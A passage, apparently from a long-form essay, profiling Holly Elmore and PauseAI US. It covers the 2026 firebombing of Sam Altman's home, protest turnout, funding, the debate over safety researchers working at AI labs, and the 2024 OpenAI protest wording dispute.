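The rule was tested on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Goldman, he had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member. Transformer quotes PauseAI's statement that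 it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Elmore told Goldman that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organize, and that the man had no official role. Her organization seems to have followed its rule. She had earlier expelled two activists who wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, and they founded a rival group, Stop AI, in 2024. In November 2025 callers told police that one of them was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company locked the offices down. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that both groups condemned violence then too. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

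A rule about conduct can't control how strangers respond to the message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring their concerns could itself feed extremism. Transformer cites climate activists, whose decades of warnings have not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. One attacker is too little evidence to decide between these views.

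The attack did count against one of Elmore's predictions. In 2023 she wrote that a few people's actions were becoming less likely to discredit the whole cause, because more of the public had its own opinions about AI. When she landed in Washington in April 2026 to prepare a peaceful demonstration, reporters were asking her about the firebombing. She now expects the public to tell the groups apart as it learns more. The similar names of two of the groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, will make that harder.

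### The rallies of 2026

Elmore believes small protests grow, and says all her organizing started small. In San Francisco the growth has been modest. Trazzi organized a rally called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, and Elmore spoke at it. Transformer puts attendance between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. PauseAI US organized the April demonstration on Capitol Hill, along with meetings with members of Congress. When Irreplaceable held its nationwide walkout in October, KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI, roughly as many as Elmore had brought to Meta three years earlier.

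The October protest drew on wider complaints. One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people into the street, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance and children will. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would drop existential risk to keep its crowds and would damage the credibility experts now have. Miles had warned Elmore of a related problem in 2023, saying that if you give people three arguments, your opponents will answer the weakest. She replied that this matters in a debate but perhaps not in a campaign. She also counts job losses among her own reasons for a pause.

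Some evidence suggests that the concerns can coexist. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Messages about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. But Leicht worries about what organizers and legislators will trade away, which a survey experiment can't measure.

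## Advocacy as a career, and the dispute over working at AI companies

Elmore thinks people who can't contribute to alignment research can still contribute to advocacy. In her July 2023 application on Manifund, she wrote that environmentalism gets its political power from people who grasp the main issues without being experts, and that AI safety had no such group. She wanted to build one. She didn't want to give these people a subject as complicated as alignment, but she was happy to give them the message "pause until it's safe".

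Elmore asked little of supporters. When Max, a listener to The Inside View, asked how to help, she suggested volunteering or using a template to email a representative. She wanted people to be able to join protests without a briefing, by making a sign at home and turning up.

Organizing protests takes skills that a research lab doesn't select for. Elmore thought the most relevant part of her years in biology was the odd jobs she did in labs that had no manager, such as ordering supplies and arranging repairs, because most of that work was figuring out what needed doing. In a November 2024 appeal for donations, PauseAI US (2024) described a staff of three, none of whom had a background in machine learning. Elmore's operations hire, Lee Green, had more than 20 years' experience in consulting. Her lobbyist, Felix De Simone, had worked on state environmental campaigns and had met with about 60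 legislative offices in Massachusetts and California. In roughly his first three months in Washington, he spoke to 16 congressional offices and was often the first person to tell them that people might lose control of AI.

### What it costs

The $85,000 Elmore requested in 2023 included $50,000 for six months' salary, from which she would pay about $10,000 in self-employment tax. She budgeted $10,000 for travel and another $10,000 for events, local transport, fees and supplies, and added a $15,000 buffer. While she waited, she lived on a gift from Greg Colbourn, a private donor, that covered two months of expenses. She had also started an online fundraiser.

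By late 2024 PauseAI US was spending, or planning to spend, just under $300,000 a year. This included $260,000 for salaries, or about $87,000 each if the three staff shared it equally, about $24,000 for running costs, and no more than $15,000 for events. The budget covered a protest every quarter, monthly flyering and social events, lobbying, and workshops where volunteers learned to write to politicians.

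This is cheap, but the funding was unreliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's main funders, had given PauseAI US several early grants but gave it nothing in its main round. This surprised Elmore, who had enough money to last until the end of the year. She asked for $150,000 to keep going until the middle of 2025, and one donor gave $90,000 of it as a single bitcoin.

Some commenters on the appeal suspected a conflict of interest because Jaan Tallinn, whose money the fund distributes, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. But Tallinn generally doesn't vote on the grants, and the commenters disagreed about whether his investments explained the fund's decision. Elmore has attributed it to effective altruism funders' dislike of protests. Either explanation could be true, or the fund may have thought other projects were better.

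Her claim is therefore more convincing as a way to recruit volunteers than as career advice. An organization that pays three salaries can use hundreds of volunteers but can't hire many of them. Someone who left research in 2023 to do what Elmore did would probably have had to raise their own salary, as she did. AI companies, by contrast, were hiring, and the 80,000 Hours job board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic.

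### The case against joining

Elmore remembers people in AI safety debating whether it was acceptable to take jobs at AI companies. The usual answer was that the companies would build AI anyway, so it was better for them to have safety teams and for worried people to have some influence. She told Trazzi that the companies had instead "captured" the people who cared. She asked him to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating and going to the same parties. She advises anyone seriously worried about AI to refuse to work for the companies building it.

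She also objects to the work itself, saying that what passes for cutting-edge safety research is "just a form of development", in which a company makes a more capable model and then tests it. She doesn't think the safety teams are pursuing anything that would fundamentally solve alignment, so she doubts the world would lose much if they left.

A company might train the same model without safety testers, so the fact that testing comes after development doesn't show that the testers cause it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay by a critic of the labs, describes some ways safety work could contribute to development. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. Research on dangerous abilities can give other people the idea of building them. Managers can move employees to work they never agreed to do, and a reputation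 for safety helps a company hire idealistic people to work on capabilities.

ChatGPT illustrates the first of these points. In the interview, Trazzi cited it as real progress because reinforcement learning from human feedback had trained the model to follow instructions and be honest. The same training also made it a product people wanted to use. It is hard to say whether someone who improves such a method has done more for safety or for sales, and the answer probably varies by project.

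The anonymous lab researcher in the 2023 debate thought the best alignment work was happening inside the companies. Elmore now accepts much of that description. She told Shapira in 2026 that the people doing technical safety work either are employed by the companies or need their permission to look at the models. She calls this unacceptable and wants outside regulation so that researchers don't depend on the companies' goodwill. Until that exists, following her advice would leave some research undone, which matters only if the research is worth more than she thinks.

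### Stigma

Elmore hoped to make jobs at AI companies less attractive. She said she knew people at OpenAI who would never have joined if doing so had carried a social stigma. In early 2024 they had high pay, interesting work and supportive colleagues, and "everybody thinks you're a hero". A small group of protesters could take away only the admiration, but she thought that might be enough to sway people who were undecided.

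Trazzi doubted it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, which he did within days. Trazzi saw no sign that the worldwide attention had made employees think harder about safety. Many seemed to conclude that the board's concern for safety was the obstacle. He thought a crowd outside the office might just make them angrier, especially if millions of people on Twitter were cheering Altman on.

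Elmore replied that employees had seemed hurt by criticism online because they want to be the good guys. She was disappointed that safety staff had joined in with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", apparently without knowing why the board had acted. She could see a reason to sign the staff letter, since Microsoft would need a safety team too, but she said the safety staff had lost their "hero safety status". She admitted that she didn't understand the crisis either and couldn't tell whether the board was doing exactly what she wanted or the opposite.

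The crisis is a poor test of her idea because employees were defending their own jobs, colleagues and shares, while she was mostly thinking of people who had not yet joined. Joe Carlsmith's case is closer to what she had in mind. He left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the decision at length, including his views on safety-minded people working at such companies. He took the job even though he thought there was a significant chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and he evidently felt that the move needed a defense.

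### Leaving and staying in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because a rival would move faster if they stopped.

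Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that earlier resignations had come with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed them.

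In his heading for this part of the 2024 interview, Trazzi says that worried people joined the companies and "stopped being vocal", which is no longer true of the most senior ones. Elmore would answer that they are still helping to build what they warn about. Hubinger's post is likely to add to the public confusion Elmore complains about.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, made a similar case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once played down the danger because he loved his work and needed to believe it was harmless. He thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He was gentler than Elmore, saying he wasn't judging those who stay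 and conceding that they have far more information and resources for doing good than outsiders do.

Bengio also offered them another place to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That is over 600 times what PauseAI US planned to spend in a year. Bengio stands to benefit if they join, since he told his readers that LawZero lacks people like them. But his offer addresses a problem with Elmore's advice, because an alignment researcher who quits may not want to organize protests or be good at it.

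Joe Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent group that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Elmore might not be satisfied with this route either, because an outside evaluator still needs the companies to give it access.

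Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left the company at about the same time. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports that Zarkesh criticized Anthropic in an open letter on 1 December for believing that it has to lead because only it will take proper precautions. He thinks this belief has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. If he is right, a safety team can do harm even when its research is good, by helping to persuade its colleagues that their company should win.

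Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh gave reasons close to Elmore's, writing about the race and its dangers, but none of these accounts mentions social disapproval. Her theory about stigma may still be right, since people who quietly turn down a job don't publish letters about it.

### The protest at OpenAI

On 12 February 2024 Elmore led a protest outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, at the end of the working day so that protesters could speak to employees. She had planned a general protest against OpenAI as the leading AI developer. On 10 January, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later Time reported that OpenAI was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made this military work the subject of the protest's "small ask", a limited demand that gives reporters something new to write about, while keeping an AI pause as the larger demand.

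Elmore mistakenly told Trazzi that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out the company's mission. OpenAI had changed its usage policy, which covers what customers may do with its products. Elmore had quoted the charter in an early draft of the press release and started using the word "charter" for both documents. She repeated the mistake aloud until she half believed that OpenAI had done something much more serious than it had.

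When she discovered the error, she spent hours finding the places where it appeared, corrected them with a note and told the protesters in their group chat. She was handling the media almost alone, and her volunteer proofreaders had missed the error. She decided that her first employee would check everything. Her low-cost operation had no one whose job was to look up the policy, as a larger organization probably would have.

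Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the correction didn't fix the bigger problem. The announcement still included the demand that OpenAI "Stop working with the Pentagon!" but didn't mention that the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools, made with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people. Samin argued that the old policy would never have stopped the company from signing a separate contract with the military, so OpenAI had not broken a promise.

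He proposed a good test for publicity, that people should become more willing to support a protest as they learn more about its subject. This protest failed the test at least once, when a housemate of his lost interest in going after hearing the details. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists went because they believed OpenAI's military work might be helping Israel. Samin called the message deceptive and asked the effective altruism community to find ways to prevent such mistakes.

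One commenter, Jason, distinguished between misleading and deceptive statements, which Samin had treated as the same. He found the announcement significantly misleading because an ordinary reader would assume that work for the Pentagon meant ordinary military work, and replacing "charter" with "usage policy" did not change that. He had no opinion on whether it was deceptive, which depends on what the writer intended. He also warned that readers who decide both sides are spinning the facts will usually do nothing, which benefits the more powerful side.

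Elmore accepted Jason's criticism. She had spent so long on the issue that she hadn't realized people would think of weapons. In a later exchange she also agreed that she should have removed the suggestion that OpenAI was being hypocritical, since that accusation made sense only if the company had broken its charter. She did not accept that the demand itself was wrong, because she saw cybersecurity as a first step toward military work that could one day include weapons. She firmly denied misleading anyone on purpose.

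Samin first said that deliberate deception wasn't his main guess. He later became less sure, because he had privately warned Elmore at the end of January that the wording could mislead people who didn't know the context. She says she found his objections confusing and thought he was arguing that the work was harmless.

The interview shows that Elmore knew the facts the announcement left out. Max told her on air that OpenAI was supposed to be providing cybersecurity tools and had ruled out weapons, and she remarked that the company had already made that promise. But she discussed these facts on a public podcast, which suggests she did not mean to hide them. Trazzi also told her that he felt uneasy about accusing a company without knowing what it was doing. She asked whether they should wait until they knew for sure, when OpenAI "strategically" kept such things from them. That is a fair complaint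 about secretive companies, but in this case the missing details were already public.

### The break with effective altruism

The day after the protest, before Samin had published his criticism, Elmore wrote on the EA Forum that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organization and would not submit to any mechanism the community set up. She also made the broader complaint there that people in the movement were afraid of opposing AI companies and of looking foolish to their own circle.

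Some readers agreed. One who had worked at OpenAI said that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone, and that such pressure affects even people who think they are immune. A technical researcher who sometimes works with the labs was also disappointed by how closely effective altruists in the San Francisco area work with them. Others thought that Elmore was blaming a whole movement for a minority's behavior, and that shouting at people rarely helps unless they have a clear, realistic plan to follow. She answered that working with AI companies ought to hurt, even for someone with a good reason, and that too many people enjoyed it.

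In the interview with Shapira, Elmore dates the final break to the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities. She expected excitement on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, but found people more interested in critiques of the book. She concluded that they had come for the technical puzzle and had never been there to save the world. Shapira was also disappointed, but relayed the site team's explanation that LessWrong exists to share new ideas and its readers already knew Yudkowsky's.

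By 2026 Elmore openly opposed many former allies. When the White House forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models that June, she was pleased to see an elected government take charge and surprised that anyone who cared about safety sympathized with the company. Shapira thought Fable had probably done more good than harm, which Elmore compared to surviving many rounds of Russian roulette.

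Shapira also challenged Elmore's habit of guessing at people's motives in public. She had said that Dean Ball, a policy writer who had just joined OpenAI, would have preferred Anthropic but couldn't get in. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this. Elmore said she was willing to speculate more than the rules of debate allow, and that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. That may be a reason to demand evidence of safety from a company, but it doesn't support a guess about one person's job applications. After the OpenAI protest, she had promised to hold PauseAI US to a stricter standard than this.

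Others later fell out with Anthropic, as Elmore had. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company, by then public and worth $1 trillion, and the safety movement that helped create it.

Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026. She told Shapira that she had once expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting outside AI companies, but that it now focuses on connecting voters with their representatives. Other groups have taken over some of the street protests. Trazzi, one of the organizers, put together the Stop the AI Race rally in March 2026.
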